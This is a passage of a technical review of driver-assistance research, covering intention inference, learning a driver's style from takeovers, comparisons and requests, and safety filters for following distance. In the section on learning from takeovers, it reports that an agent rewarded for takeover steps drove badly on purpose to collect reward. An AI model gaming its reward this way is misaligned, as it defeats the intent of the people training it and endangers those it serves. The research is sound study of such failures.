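Dream2Assist helped skilled drivers less. On the hairpin section, near-perfect drivers who wanted to pass made less progress, drove more slowly and crashed more often with it than without it.

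Recognising the driver's intention was easier than helping with it. On the training data, Dream2Assist scored between 0.95 and 1 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1. A simpler assistant without the world model's memory scored 0.98 when the choice was between passing and staying behind, yet it regularly steered drivers off the track.

### Tests with people

All the drivers in these tests were synthetic, and one of their objectives was a fixed preference for overtaking on the left or the right. The behaviour of the 48 people in the simulator study, who drove without Dream2Assist, casts some doubt on that objective. Only six of them consistently favoured one side, and the group as a whole passed on the left and the right about equally often. Most people seem to choose a side for each overtake.

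DeCastro and colleagues planned to test Dream2Assist with people, but no such test appears to have followed. Later racing studies with human drivers tested other kinds of help. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025), with 50 participants, and *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) studied teaching. *Safety with Agency* (2025) tested a safety filter, with 83 participants according to Princeton University's *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn’t Drive You Off the Track*.

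The system in *Follow My Lead* (Weiss and Gerdes, 2023) is a closer match. It plans several manoeuvres in parallel, infers which one the driver intends, and shares control of the steering, throttle and brakes with the driver to carry it out. In experiments with overtaking and lane changes, the driver could lead the system from one manoeuvre to the next. These experiments show that the approach can work with a person at the wheel, but they don't show how often it would misread an ordinary driver.

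*Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) also tested intention inference in a simpler navigation task, in which participants steered by keyboard in a simulation. Most preferred a probabilistic method to one that often forced them onto a shorter path. The preferred method still sometimes overrode their commands, and 2.7% of the trials ended unfinished.

### SAFe-Copilot

Dream2Assist chooses between two intentions that its designers specified. *SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) uses a more flexible method based on a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. The system first turns the car's planned path into a label such as "stop" or "turn", and the driver's inputs into phrases such as "strong braking". The model receives these descriptions with three camera images taken over one second, infers what the driver is trying to do, and then chooses the driver's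 plan, the agent's plan or a combination.

In one example, a parked car's open door blocks the lane, and the driver steers left around it while other traffic approaches. The driver's plan risks a collision, while the agent's plan makes too little progress. The model combines the driver's and agent's aims instead of averaging their paths, going around the door when it is safe and then returning to the lane.

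Nguyen and colleagues wrote 40 scenarios with correct and incorrect driver plans, and varied how often the simulated driver was right. The system accepted every correct plan. Of the plans it accepted, 88% were correct when the driver was right half the time, and 80% when the driver was right a quarter of the time. The 80% figure is hard to reconcile with the reported accuracy of 90%, because together they imply that 40% of the driver's plans were correct, rather than a quarter. A set of written rules did worse, partly because it rejected every manoeuvre across a solid yellow line, including those needed to get past an obstacle.

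In an online survey with 38 responses, people agreed with the system's choice in 92% of cases and found it unacceptable in about 5%. They saw the same still images and text as the model and judged an imaginary driver's situation. They might be less accepting if the system had just overruled their own steering.

On a driving benchmark with 180 scenarios, the system asked for human input when the automated planner was uncertain. Compared with the planner alone, this lowered the collision rate from 46% to 39% and raised the share of the route completed from 66% to 74%. This comparison can't separate the benefit of good arbitration from the benefit of having a human to ask. Nguyen and colleagues leave more extensive tests with live drivers to future work. On a real road, the model would also have to answer before the gap in traffic closed.

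### An intention outside the list

The probabilities on a list always add up to 100%, even if the right manoeuvre is missing. Suppose the driver behind the lorry wants to turn left into a farm track, and so indicates left and brakes. With invented numbers, this behaviour has a probability of 2% if the driver is about to pass and 0.1% if the driver is staying behind. Starting from 20% for passing,

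P(pass) = (0.2 × 0.02) / (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.001) ≈ 83%

The agent is now fairly confident about a manoeuvre the driver isn't considering, and may accelerate while the driver is braking for the turn. Both numbers were small because neither manoeuvre explains the behaviour well, but the division removes this information. An agent can keep it by checking how probable the behaviour was under any of the manoeuvres it considers. *GUIDER* (2026) describes a robot, designed by Zurek and colleagues, that does this and returns control to the user when no known intention fits. In a car, this would withdraw the help in unusual situations, when the driver might need it most.

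Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, use a large language model to update the list of possible goals during the task. The model proposes new goals from a description of the scene, and the person's inputs raise or lower the probability of each. The robot still returns control if none fits. In a study with 12 people and a robot arm, participants spent less time steering the arm themselves and were more satisfied than with existing methods, although they had to correct small errors in the robot's movements. The language model updates the list more slowly than the robot moves, and this delay matters more in a car at 90 km/h than for a robot arm at a kitchen table.

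A short list of possible goals also limits what the person can make the machine do. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (Aronson and Short, 2024) proves that if the assistance uses a person's input only to estimate the goal and then chooses the action itself, the person can obtain only actions that are best for some mixture of the listed goals. A driver with such an assistant could not make it turn into a farm track that is not on the list. Blending and haptic shared control avoid this because the driver's command also reaches the wheels directly.

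### A change of mind

A driver may follow the lorry for a while and then decide to pass. Javdani and colleagues assume that the goal stays fixed. Aronson and Short show that this causes a problem when the goal changes, because each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds, and evidence for the old intention accumulates without limit. If the odds start even and every half-second of following doubles the odds that the driver will stay, they reach about a million to one after ten seconds. The driver then has to give ten seconds of equally strong evidence for passing just to bring them back to even.

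Aronson and Short propose that the agent gradually forget old evidence. If L is the logarithm of the odds and v is the new evidence, the update becomes

L_new = k × L_old + v

with k between 0 and 1. In the example, k = 0.8 keeps the odds from rising above 32 to 1, or 97%. When the driver changes their mind, passing becomes the likelier manoeuvre after two seconds instead of more than ten. The drawback is that stray movements count for more. A single half-second of contrary steering lowers the probability of staying from 97% to 89%.

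DeCastro and colleagues also tested Dream2Assist with intentions that change. Partway through a drive, they replaced the synthetic driver with one that had the opposite goal, and they ran 50 such drives for each direction of the switch. The assistant identified the intention correctly more than 90% of the time before the switch. Accuracy then dropped sharply and, in the examples they show, took four to eight seconds to recover. A car at 90 km/h travels 100 to 200 metres in that time.

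Dream2Assist still prevented more collisions and preserved more progress after the switch than Dreamer did, though neither assistant was trained on such changes. Replacing one driver with another is a harder test than an ordinary change of mind, because a person who decides to pass may look for a gap first, which would give the assistant some warning.

### Evidence altered by the agent's own steering

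When the agent assists, it changes the movements from which it infers the driver's intention. Suppose it estimates a 60% probability that the driver intends to pass, and steers slightly to the left to help. If it then treats the car's drift to the left as new evidence, with the same numbers as before, its estimate rises to 90% although the driver has done nothing. The agent then steers more firmly, which raises the next estimate further.

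Javdani and colleagues prevent this feedback by using only the person's joystick inputs as evidence, not the robot's own actions. Separating the two is harder in a car because the torque at the wheel doesn't show whether the driver is steering or only holding on. Aronson and Short also point to earlier research in which people explored how an assistant behaved and changed their inputs to get the result they wanted. Their inputs then reflect what they have learned about the assistant as well as what they want.

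Dream2Assist infers the driver's intention from the combined movement of driver and assistant. DeCastro and colleagues argue that the estimate still mostly reflects the driver, partly because a penalty keeps the assistant's interventions small. That argument is weakest for poor drivers, because the assistant intervenes most with them. The synthetic drivers could react to where the car went, but they could not learn to give way to the assistant or push back harder, as people might after a few laps.

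## Adapting the agent to a driver's preferred style

An agent that correctly infers that the driver wants to pass the lorry must still choose how close to get before pulling out, how hard to accelerate and how large a gap in oncoming traffic to accept. Drivers differ in these choices, and recordings of their ordinary driving are a poor guide to how they want a car to drive. Researchers have therefore tried other signals, including takeovers, choices between two ways of driving, adjustable weights and requests in words. Most of the resulting systems do all the driving while a person supervises or sets the style, but an agent that shares control could learn from the same signals.

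### Learning from takeovers

A driver who takes over shows the agent that its action was unacceptable and that another was better. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on both facts, without a reward function. In their method, a person watches the agent drive in a simulator and takes control by holding down a button. During a takeover, the computer records both the person's action, which the car carries out, and the action the agent would have taken.

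Many reinforcement learning agents estimate a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, and choose the action with the highest value. Normally this value is the total future reward the agent expects. Peng and colleagues have no reward to add up, so they set some of the values directly. They train the agent's network towards +1 for the person's action and −1 for the overruled one, by minimising

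(Q(s, a_human) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_agent) + 1)²

Takeovers cover only a few situations, so the labels have to spread to others. For every recorded step, with or without a takeover, training also moves the value of the action towards

γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions available there, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the driver takes over and brakes when the car is 1 second behind the lorry. Braking then has a value of 1, and holding speed has a value of −1. The value of the action that led there moves towards 0.9, and the value of the action before that moves towards 0.81. Switching off this spreading of value to earlier actions cut the agent's success rate in the main test from 86% to 22%.

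The formula has a drawback for learning a driver's style because it uses the best action in the next situation. Once the agent has learned the driver's correction, that correction is the best action, so the driver's good braking can give a high value to the agent's earlier decision to get too close. The agent learns directly to brake at 1 second, but only indirectly, if at all, to stay further back.

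Peng and colleagues found that giving the agent an ordinary reward of +1 for each step of a takeover didn't work, although it would have been simpler. The agent drove badly so that the person would take over and it would collect the reward. The researchers couldn't balance this with a reward of −1 for the overruled action, because the car never carried out that action and its consequences were unknown.

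Takeovers become rare as the agent improves, so half the data in each training batch comes from takeovers. Without this balance, an agent may forget brief manoeuvres such as pulling away from a standstill, even after several demonstrations.

### Wrong actions and missed takeovers

Peng and colleagues prove a limit on how often the car does something the person doesn't want during training. The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the person's own actions are unwanted with a probability of at most ε. The second is that, at any step, the probability that the agent does something unwanted and the person fails to take over is at most κ. If the person is in control for a share ψ of the time, the expected number of unwanted actions, with later ones discounted, is at most

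(κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

With invented error rates of κ = 1% and ε = 2%, and a person who drives 37% of the time, the numerator is 1.74%. When the person drives only 5% of the time, it is 1.1%, nearly all of it from missed takeovers (κ). As the agent improves and the person drives less, the guarantee depends more on the person's attention. But drivers tend to pay less attention as they get used to assistance, so κ may rise when the guarantee depends on it most.

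The method also treats the absence of a takeover as approval and labels every correction +1, regardless of why the driver made it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they assume people are attentive and always demonstrate the right action, and that poor demonstrations damage learning.

### What the takeover experiments measured

Five students aged 20 to 30 trained the agents in three driving simulators. The table gives results from one of them, MetaDrive, which tests agents on roads that were not in their training. Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) is an older method that also learns from takeovers. TD3 and SAC are standard reinforcement learning methods that use the simulator's own reward.

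| Trained by | Steps of driving | Crashes in training | Test drives that reached the destination | Crashes per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy value propagation | 40,000 | 77 | 86% | 0.90 |
| IWR | 45,000 | 52 | 47% | 1.46 |
| TD3 | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 70% | 0.47 |
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 82% | 0.73 |

The new method needed far less driving and caused far fewer crashes during training than TD3, which would matter with a person in the car. The trained agent also reached its destination more often than TD3's, but it crashed about twice as often. A person driving in the same simulator reached the destination 97% of the time, with 0.39 crashes per drive.

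In CARLA, the agent learned within half an hour and completed 73% of its test drives, compared with 60% for IWR. In a version of the game *Grand Theft Auto V*, it learned in 16 minutes, and TD3 needed about 15 times as many steps to learn the same thing. The researchers reported results from the best saved version of the agent for each method, which probably makes all the results look somewhat better than they would be in use.

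These results show that takeovers can teach an agent to drive. They are much weaker evidence that the agent learns one person's style, because the researchers told participants the goal of each task and how the simulator would score it. The closest measure of style is a questionnaire that asked participants how well the agent complied with their intentions. They gave the new method an average of 4.8 out of 5 and IWR 4.0.

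### Exceeding the driver's example

An agent that learns only from takeovers can't do much better than the person who trains it. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a limitation and gives the example of a cautious driver who slows down behind another vehicle when overtaking might be more effective.

In their method, the agent first learns from takeovers, much as in proxy value propagation. A copy of the trained policy then practises without a person and learns to maximise a hand-written reward for progress, speed and arrival. A collision loses 5 points, as much as the agent earns for five metres of progress under the simulator's standard weights, as listed by Peng and colleagues.

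The car then switches between the human-guided policy and the self-taught one. A second network estimates the total reward each would earn, as an average Q and a standard deviation σ. The confidence that the self-taught policy is better is

P = Φ((Q_self − Q_human) / √(σ_self² + σ_human²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The car uses the self-taught policy only when P is above 85%. If the averages are 12 and 10 points and both standard deviations are 1, P is 92% and the self-taught policy drives. If both standard deviations are 2, P is 76% and the human-guided policy drives.

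After both stages, the agent in MetaDrive reached its destination in 91% of test drives, with 0.16 crashes per drive, compared with 83% and 0.31 after the first stage alone. Li and colleagues also list 0.898 crashes per drive for the original proxy value propagation. Peng and colleagues published the same number with the same spread, but their other results for that method differ from those Li and colleagues list, so this comparison may combine two different experiments.

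In one congested scene, the human-guided policy slowed down and waited, while the full system accelerated and overtook. Li and colleagues count this as an improvement because the car finished sooner and earned more reward. For a driver who wanted to wait, it would be the reverse of the misalignment in the lorry example. The confidence test compares only points from the hand-written reward, so a driver's preference for waiting has no effect once the reward clearly favours overtaking.

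Li and colleagues also trained a real vehicle on campus roads at Tianjin University for 100,000 steps, or just under three hours at ten steps a second. An operator could override it at any time. The vehicle completed the training route, and on a second route it got past obstacles and through a busy junction. Li and colleagues report no crash rate, comparison with another method or measure of style for these drives.

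### Fitting a reward to comparisons

A driver who finds it hard to describe a style may still be able to say which of two rides was better. To learn from such choices, engineers usually assume that a person is more likely to choose the ride with the higher reward:

P(A rather than B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

This logistic formula is the noisily rational model from inverse reinforcement learning, limited to two options. The engineer presents both options and so has less doubt about what else the driver could have chosen.

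Suppose that ride A keeps 2 seconds behind the lorry and never brakes harder than 1 m/s², while ride B keeps 1 second and brakes at up to 2 m/s². The reward has one weight for the gap and one for the hardest braking, and both start at 0, so the predicted chance of choosing A is 50%. The driver chooses A. Each weight then changes by

step size × (1 − P(A rather than B)) × (feature in A − feature in B)

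With a step size of 1, the weight for the gap rises by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, and the weight for braking falls by 0.5. Ride A now scores 0.5 and ride B −0.5, so the predicted chance of choosing A rises to 73%. If the driver chooses A again, each weight changes by only 0.27, because the predicted chance of that choice was already higher.

The update changed both weights, but the driver may have cared only about the braking. The engineer could find out with a second pair of rides that differ in just one respect. The form of the reward can also be a problem, since a positive weight on the gap gives a 10-second gap a higher reward than a 2-second one. To learn that a driver likes 2 seconds best, the engineer needs a feature that can peak at 2 seconds.

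### A continuous style value

People get tired of comparing rides, and a neural network may need thousands of comparisons. Liu and colleagues' system, STAGE, uses rules instead of people. It also uses the logistic formula, but to compare how aggressive two recorded actions are. The result is a style value from −1 (conservative) to +1 (aggressive), with 0 for regular driving.

The rules give a higher score for more speed and more throttle. When another vehicle is within 20 metres, they also add points for being close to it and for deviating from the lane line, as a sign of overtaking. Because the network learns to match these rules, its style value reflects the engineers' definition of aggressive driving. Under that definition, moving over to leave a lorry more room could count as aggressive.

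The driving data came from people who deliberately varied their style while driving in MetaDrive with a steering wheel and pedals. A second network learned from these recordings to imitate human driving at a given style value. A separate set of variables captures differences unrelated to aggressiveness, such as the steering needed to follow a roundabout. The driver sets the style value with a slider. The car stayed behind slower traffic at low values and overtook it at high values.

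To test how well STAGE matches a style, Liu and colleagues calculated the style value at each moment of a human drive, gave STAGE those values as its settings, and measured the style of the resulting drive. STAGE matched the human's style more closely than a system limited to three fixed styles did. But STAGE's own scoring network measured the style of both drives, so although the test shows that the car follows its style setting, it doesn't show whether a driver would recognise or like the result.

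Liu and colleagues admit that the same style value can feel different in different situations. One setting might produce full acceleration from a standstill but a slow turn at a junction, so a driver might have to keep adjusting the slider. They suggest better scoring rules or using several style values instead of one, though using several would need much more data.

### Adjustable weights

A single slider can't distinguish a driver who wants to go fast and smoothly from one who wants to go fast and corner hard. Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, use four weights instead, for aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency. A fixed core reward for basic driving covers progress, collisions, lane keeping and speed limits. In effect, the agent maximises

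R = R_core + w₁R_aggressive + w₂R_comfort + w₃R_speed + w₄R_efficiency

The style terms are measurable. For instance, the comfort score falls with sudden changes in steering, throttle, speed and acceleration, and the aggressiveness score rises with strong acceleration and fast turning.

Suppose the car can pull out briskly or gently, and the two manoeuvres score the same on everything except aggressiveness and comfort. The brisk manoeuvre scores 0.6 for aggressiveness and 0.2 for comfort, and the gentle one scores 0.1 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.8 on aggressiveness and 0.2 on comfort, the brisk manoeuvre has the higher total, 0.52 to 0.26. With the weights reversed, the gentle one has the higher total, 0.74 to 0.28.

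Changing the weights would ordinarily mean retraining the agent. Surmann and colleagues avoid this by making the weights an input to the policy, like the camera image. They choose new weights at random for every training drive, and also reuse recorded experience as if the driver had chosen different weights. The agent learns one policy that covers all combinations of weights, and the driver can change them during a drive.

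The weights had the intended effect in CARLA. Through one right turn, the car reached 15 km/h with the speed setting and averaged about 7 km/h with the comfort setting. The highest sideways acceleration was 4.2 m/s² with the aggressive setting and 0.9 m/s² with the comfort setting. Over 480 drives, more weight on comfort made the ride smoother and slower, and more weight on aggressiveness made it less smooth (p < 0.001 for each).

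The agent drove poorly. Its best version completed 57% of its routes on average, and its driving score, which also penalises collisions and other faults, was 42%. It also ignored traffic lights. The agent's style might therefore look different once it has learned to handle traffic better.

As with a settings menu, drivers may choose weights without knowing how the car will behave. The weights add up to a fixed total, so asking for more comfort means asking for less of something else. The core reward stays constant, but it is only one term in a sum, so a style term can outweigh it.

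### Driver profiles and spoken requests

Drivers are more likely to say that they are late for work than to describe what they want as a set of weights. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines such everyday requests with a profile of each driver's long-term habits.

Thirty people used a steering wheel and pedals to drive 20 scenarios each in the CARLA simulator, including overtaking, merging, junctions and pedestrians who stepped out. They also filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving. One network turns the questionnaire into a driver embedding, a list of numbers that represents the driver. A second network turns short stretches of driving into lists of the same kind. Training brings the two lists closer together when they belong to the same person and moves them apart when they don't.

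Once trained, the system needs only a driver's questionnaire answers, so it can serve someone whose driving it has never recorded. However, two people who give the same answers get the same embedding, however differently they drive. The driving policy takes the embedding as an input and learns from a reward for acting as that driver did in the recordings, so the embedding represents the driver's habits rather than their preferences.

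Requests work differently. Each scenario has nine instructions, which express a conservative, neutral or aggressive style with three degrees of directness. The reward for following them is

R = w_s × R_safety + w_e × R_efficiency + w_c × R_comfort

The safety term is 1 if the time-to-collision is at or above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The efficiency term is highest at a preferred speed, and the comfort term is 1 while steering and acceleration stay within limits. A large language model proposes the weights, threshold, preferred speed and limits for each instruction and scenario, and human experts then review them. A request for aggressive driving raises the weight on efficiency and the preferred speed, and lowers the time-to-collision threshold.

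The time-to-collision threshold changes what counts as safe. A car doing 90 km/h behind a lorry doing 70 closes the gap at 5.6 metres a second, so at 20 metres the time-to-collision is 3.6 seconds. If a conservative request set the threshold at 4 seconds, the car would already have lost the safety reward. If an aggressive request set it at 2 seconds, the car would keep the full reward until it was 11 metres away. If the agent treats "I'm late" as an aggressive request, the driver has asked for smaller safety margins, perhaps without realising it.

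### How well the profiles matched

Wang and colleagues trained the profile system on 25 of the 30 drivers and held out the other five for testing. They sorted the drivers into groups with similar driving, then checked how often the car's driving fell into the right group. Ten evaluators also compared the car's driving with recordings of the driver and rated the similarity from 1 to 10. The table gives the results for two drivers from the training set and two new ones. For comparison, Wang and colleagues also adapted Surmann and colleagues' method, calculating the weights from each driver's recordings.

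| Driver | Right group: profile | Right group: weights | Similarity: profile | Similarity: weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in training) | 92% | 42% | 8.7 | 5.1 |
| 2 (in training) | 92% | 58% | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| 3 (new) | 83% | 25% | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| 4 (new) | 83% | 33% | 8.0 | 3.5 |

The profiles did much better, even for new drivers. But each percentage comes from only 12 routes, so 92% means 11 routes. Being classified in the right group also shows only that the car drove like that kind of driver, not that it drove like that particular person.

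In a separate study of the requests, five evaluators watched short clips and rated how well each matched the requested style, along with its comfort and apparent safety. For aggressive overtaking, Wang and colleagues' model received an average rating of 8.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for SimLingo, the driving model they started from, and 7.6 for a version with three fixed styles. The evaluators knew which style each clip was supposed to show, which may have influenced their ratings.

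### Whether style costs safety

Surmann et al. and Wang et al. both state that their systems adapt to the driver while maintaining safety or avoiding collisions. The table compares the evidence for the three systems that let a person set the driving style.

| System | Simulator | Safety-related result | Compared with | Separate results by style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | MetaDrive | 92% of the distance completed safely | 79% with three fixed styles | No |
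| Surmann and colleagues | CARLA | 57% of the route completed | Other versions of the same system | No |
| Wang and colleagues | CARLA | 67% to 72% of routes successful | 66% for SimLingo | Yes |

Liu and colleagues' result comes from 20 random scenarios that differed widely, so part of the lead could be due to chance. The result also doesn't show how safe the car is at the aggressive end of the slider. Surmann and colleagues averaged their collision rates over 540 combinations of weights, so a dangerous combination could go unnoticed. They compared different cameras and image-processing networks but did not include an agent without adjustable style, so their experiment can't show how much adjustability reduced performance, if at all.

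Only Wang and colleagues give separate results for each style. They ended every route at the first collision. The table shows the share of successful routes for their full system, a version that keeps the three weights fixed, and SimLingo.

| Requested style | Full system | Fixed weights | SimLingo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 67.4% | 71.0% | 65.8% |
| Neutral | 71.0% | 70.6% | 65.9% |
| Conservative | 71.6% | 71.1% | 65.6% |

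The full system's success rate was no lower than SimLingo's in any style. But both of Wang and colleagues' versions had extra training with a safety reward, which SimLingo did not, so the version with fixed weights is the fairer comparison. In the aggressive style, the full system's success rate was 3.6 percentage points lower than that version's. The full system also had about 15% more failed routes when asked to drive aggressively than when asked to drive conservatively. The fixed-weight version avoided this loss partly because it barely changed its driving between styles.

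Some drivers may also have larger losses than the average. In emergency braking scenarios, an aggressive request lowered the driving score from 95 to 84 for the profile of driver 1, who was already among the fastest. The other three profiles in the comparison lost 2 points or less. These scores come from very few routes, but they suggest that a request and a profile that both favour speed can create more risk together than either does alone.

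The evidence therefore supports only the claim that, in a simulator, an agent can offer several styles and still drive at least as safely as the model it started from, although its most aggressive style is less safe than its cautious one. That difference could be larger or smaller in real traffic. Liu and colleagues stayed in a simulator because testing very aggressive driving in a real car is dangerous, and the other two groups leave tests in real vehicles to future work.

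Researchers have tested some language-based systems on real roads. Wang and colleagues cite Talk2Drive, which used the language model GPT-4 to interpret passengers' commands in field experiments. It reduced takeovers at simple junctions and in car parks with little traffic.

### Recognisable style and wanted style

Basu and colleagues' simulator study showed that a car can drive recognisably like its owner without driving the way the owner wants. The high similarity ratings for Wang and colleagues' profiles are evidence only of resemblance, because the evaluators judged whether the car's driving matched a driver's recordings. A profile that accurately copied someone's tailgating would have scored well even if that person didn't want the car to tailgate.

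Takeovers, comparisons and requests are closer to what a driver wants, since each reflects the driver's opinion of the car's driving. But researchers seldom measured whether the finished system drove the way the driver wanted. Peng and colleagues' compliance ratings, from five participants, come closest. A stronger test would repeat Basu and colleagues' comparison with these systems, then have drivers use the style they chose for some weeks while researchers recorded how often they took over.

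A system that uses both a profile and a request also needs a way to weight them. In the emergency braking scenarios, the car averaged 17 km/h with driver 2's profile, and an aggressive request raised this to only 18. With driver 1's profile, the same request raised the average from 29 to 34. A cautious driver who is late for a train may want a slightly brisker version of their usual driving, or may want to drive like driver 1 for once. The similarity ratings can't show which, because they only compare the car's driving with the driver's past driving.

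## Keeping safety limits independent of preferences

When a driver asks for a more aggressive style, the car may save time partly by leaving smaller safety margins. A designer who wants to prevent this has to set a safety limit that the driver's preferences cannot change.

### Weights, priority and filters

When a reward is a weighted sum, safety is one term among several, and large enough gains on the others can outweigh it. The racing assistant built by DeCastro and colleagues has this kind of reward, which adds a collision penalty to the points for serving the driver's inferred objective. Increasing the penalty discourages risky manoeuvres but doesn't rule them out.

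Suppose an agent can follow the car ahead at one of three time headways, with invented points for each.

| Time headway | Safety | Driver's preference | Total | Total with preference doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | −5 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 1.5 s | −2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 2.5 s | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The agent first chooses a following gap of 1.5 seconds. If a style setting doubles the weight on the driver's preference, the agent shortens the gap to 1 second, although nobody changed the safety points.

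Under strict priority, the agent compares the options on safety alone and uses the preference only to break ties. It keeps a 2.5-second headway however much weight the preference has. But exact ties are rare, so the preference hardly ever affects the choice, and the agent would keep a 4-second headway or stay parked if it had those options. The designer can avoid this by treating every headway above a minimum as equally safe and using the preference to choose among them.

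A safety filter enforces a minimum after the driver or the agent has chosen a command, and changes the command only if it would take the car out of a defined safe region. With a minimum of 1.5 seconds, the agent with the doubled weight still requests 1 second but gets 1.5, and doubling the weight again does not change the result.

A safety filter doesn't require knowledge of what the driver is trying to do. *Highly Parallelized Data-Driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019) presents a method designed to work without that knowledge. The method tests many possible inputs against a learned model of the person and machine together, and aims to improve safety without restricting what the user can do. Such a filter could therefore prevent a collision even when the agent has wrongly inferred the driver's intention.

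The limit is independent only if preferences can't reach it. In Drive My Way, an aggressive request lowers the time-to-collision threshold itself.

### A filter for following a car

Let d be the gap to the car ahead in metres, v the driver's own speed, v_lead the speed of the car ahead and T the shortest time headway the filter allows. The safety margin is

h = d − T v

This margin is zero at a headway of exactly T and negative when the car is too close. The gap changes at the rate v_lead − v, and the driver's speed changes at the rate a, the car's acceleration. The margin therefore changes at the rate

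(v_lead − v) − T a

A filter that waited until the margin reached zero might then need harder braking than the car can manage. The usual solution is to let the margin shrink only in proportion to what is left of it. With a positive constant g, the condition is

(v_lead − v) − T a ≥ −g h

and solving for the acceleration gives

a ≤ [(v_lead − v) + g (d − T v)] / T

Engineers call h a control barrier function. If the condition always holds, a margin that starts at h₀ is at least h₀ e^(−g t) after t seconds, so it never becomes negative.

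Suppose the driver is doing 30 m/s (108 km/h) when a car doing 25 m/s moves into the lane 50 metres ahead. With T = 1.5 seconds and g = 0.5,

a ≤ [(25 − 30) + 0.5 × (50 − 45)] / 1.5 ≈ −1.7 m/s²

The car must brake at about 1.7 m/s² or harder, whatever the driver wants. If the driver holds the speed or presses the accelerator, the filter brakes at that rate. If the driver is already braking at 3 m/s², the filter changes nothing.

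The constant g sets how early the filter acts. If the slower car had been in the lane all along and the driver had kept to 30 m/s, the filter would have started braking at a gap of 55 metres and peaked at about 1.1 m/s². With g = 2, it would have started at 47.5 metres and peaked at about 1.9 m/s². Waiting longer leaves more of the driving to the driver but makes the filter brake harder.

### What the proof assumes

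The proof holds only if the sensors are correct. If they measure a 50-metre gap as 55 metres, the formula allows the car to hold its speed instead of requiring it to brake at 1.7 m/s².

To maintain the safety margin, the filter also needs brakes that respond immediately and are strong enough. On ice, the tyres may provide only 1 m/s² of deceleration, so the margin can run out even if the filter commands the right braking.

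The formula also depends on the car ahead behaving predictably. It uses that car's current speed, so it accounts for ordinary slowing. But if the car ahead hits something and stops instantly, a driver following at 30 m/s with the minimum gap of 45 metres will hit it, because stopping takes 56 metres even when braking hard at 8 m/s².

### The filter as a source of conflict

When both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, a driver content with a 1.2-second headway follows at 36 metres. This is 9 metres less than the filter's minimum, so the formula requires braking at 3 m/s². The gap opens, the driver presses the accelerator to close it, and the filter intervenes again. A driver who keeps a 2-second headway has a gap of 60 metres and may accelerate at up to 5 m/s², which is more than most people would want at that speed. While holding a steady speed, this driver would notice the filter only if the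 car ahead were 7.5 m/s slower.

The same safety filter interferes constantly with a driver who follows closely and hardly ever with one who keeps a longer gap. The close follower may switch it off and lose its protection in emergencies too. Another driver may keep a foot on the accelerator and let the filter regulate the distance, using a last defence as cruise control.

The filter can also obstruct a safe manoeuvre. A driver at 90 km/h who plans to overtake a lorry doing 70 km/h may stay in the lane until quite close to it and then steer out. With the same T and g, the filter starts braking at a gap of about 49 metres, when the driver needs the speed to overtake. The filter could make an exception for a driver who is about to change lanes, but then its safety would depend on inferring the driver's intention correctly.

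### False alarms and missed obstacles

*Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) explains that automatic emergency braking, already common in cars, brakes hard in the last second or two before a crash. If the system brakes for a vehicle that isn't there, the car behind may hit the braking car. Manufacturers therefore tune these systems to give extremely few false alarms, which makes them miss more real dangers. A filter that brakes earlier and more gently can be allowed more false alarms, because each one is less dangerous. Drivers may still lose patience with a car that keeps slowing down for no visible reason.

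In the opposite case, the driver reacts to something the sensors have missed. Suppose a driver swerves onto the hard shoulder to avoid a ladder in the lane. A steering filter that has detected the edge of the road but not the ladder will resist the swerve, and may steer the car back towards the ladder, even though its calculations are correct for what it has detected.

The system can defer to the driver when its sensors are unreliable. In one scenario built by Nguyen and colleagues, sun glare had washed out the camera image and the driver was braking. Their language model identified the image as unusable and deferred to the driver. This works only if the system detects the failure, and it would have no sign of one if the sensors missed a ladder on a clear day. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's software for detecting poor visibility did not do so in time.

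### Minimal-intervention control

A filter for a whole car has to handle steering and braking together. Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Nonlinear Trajectory Generation for Parallel Autonomy with a Dynamic Vehicle Model*, developed one that they call parallel autonomy. The person drives, and the system looks for the safe plan closest to what the person is doing. If δ is the steering angle, the main quantity it minimises is

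(a − a_driver)² + 2 (δ − δ_driver)²

Safety is not part of this sum. The system considers only plans that keep the car on the road, within the speed limit and below an accepted probability of hitting anyone. It can't exceed these limits to reduce a plan's deviation from the driver's input.

Each plan covers about nine seconds, but the car carries out only the first step before the system plans again. The system assumes that the driver's current steering and acceleration will continue, rather than predicting what the driver will do next. It reduces the weight on these inputs to 10% of its starting value within half a second. Later parts of the plan mostly follow the lane and make progress. The system also constantly applies a mild pull towards the middle of the lane, so that the driver feels a small correction before a large one is needed.

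Schwarting and colleagues guarantee that the planned path avoids collisions if the system knows the road, the obstacles and roughly where other road users will go, and if its software finds a solution. They acknowledge that a solution may not always exist. A car can satisfy every limit now and have no safe plan a moment later. The software may also find a safe plan that isn't the closest to the driver's input, such as one that passes an obstacle on the other side.

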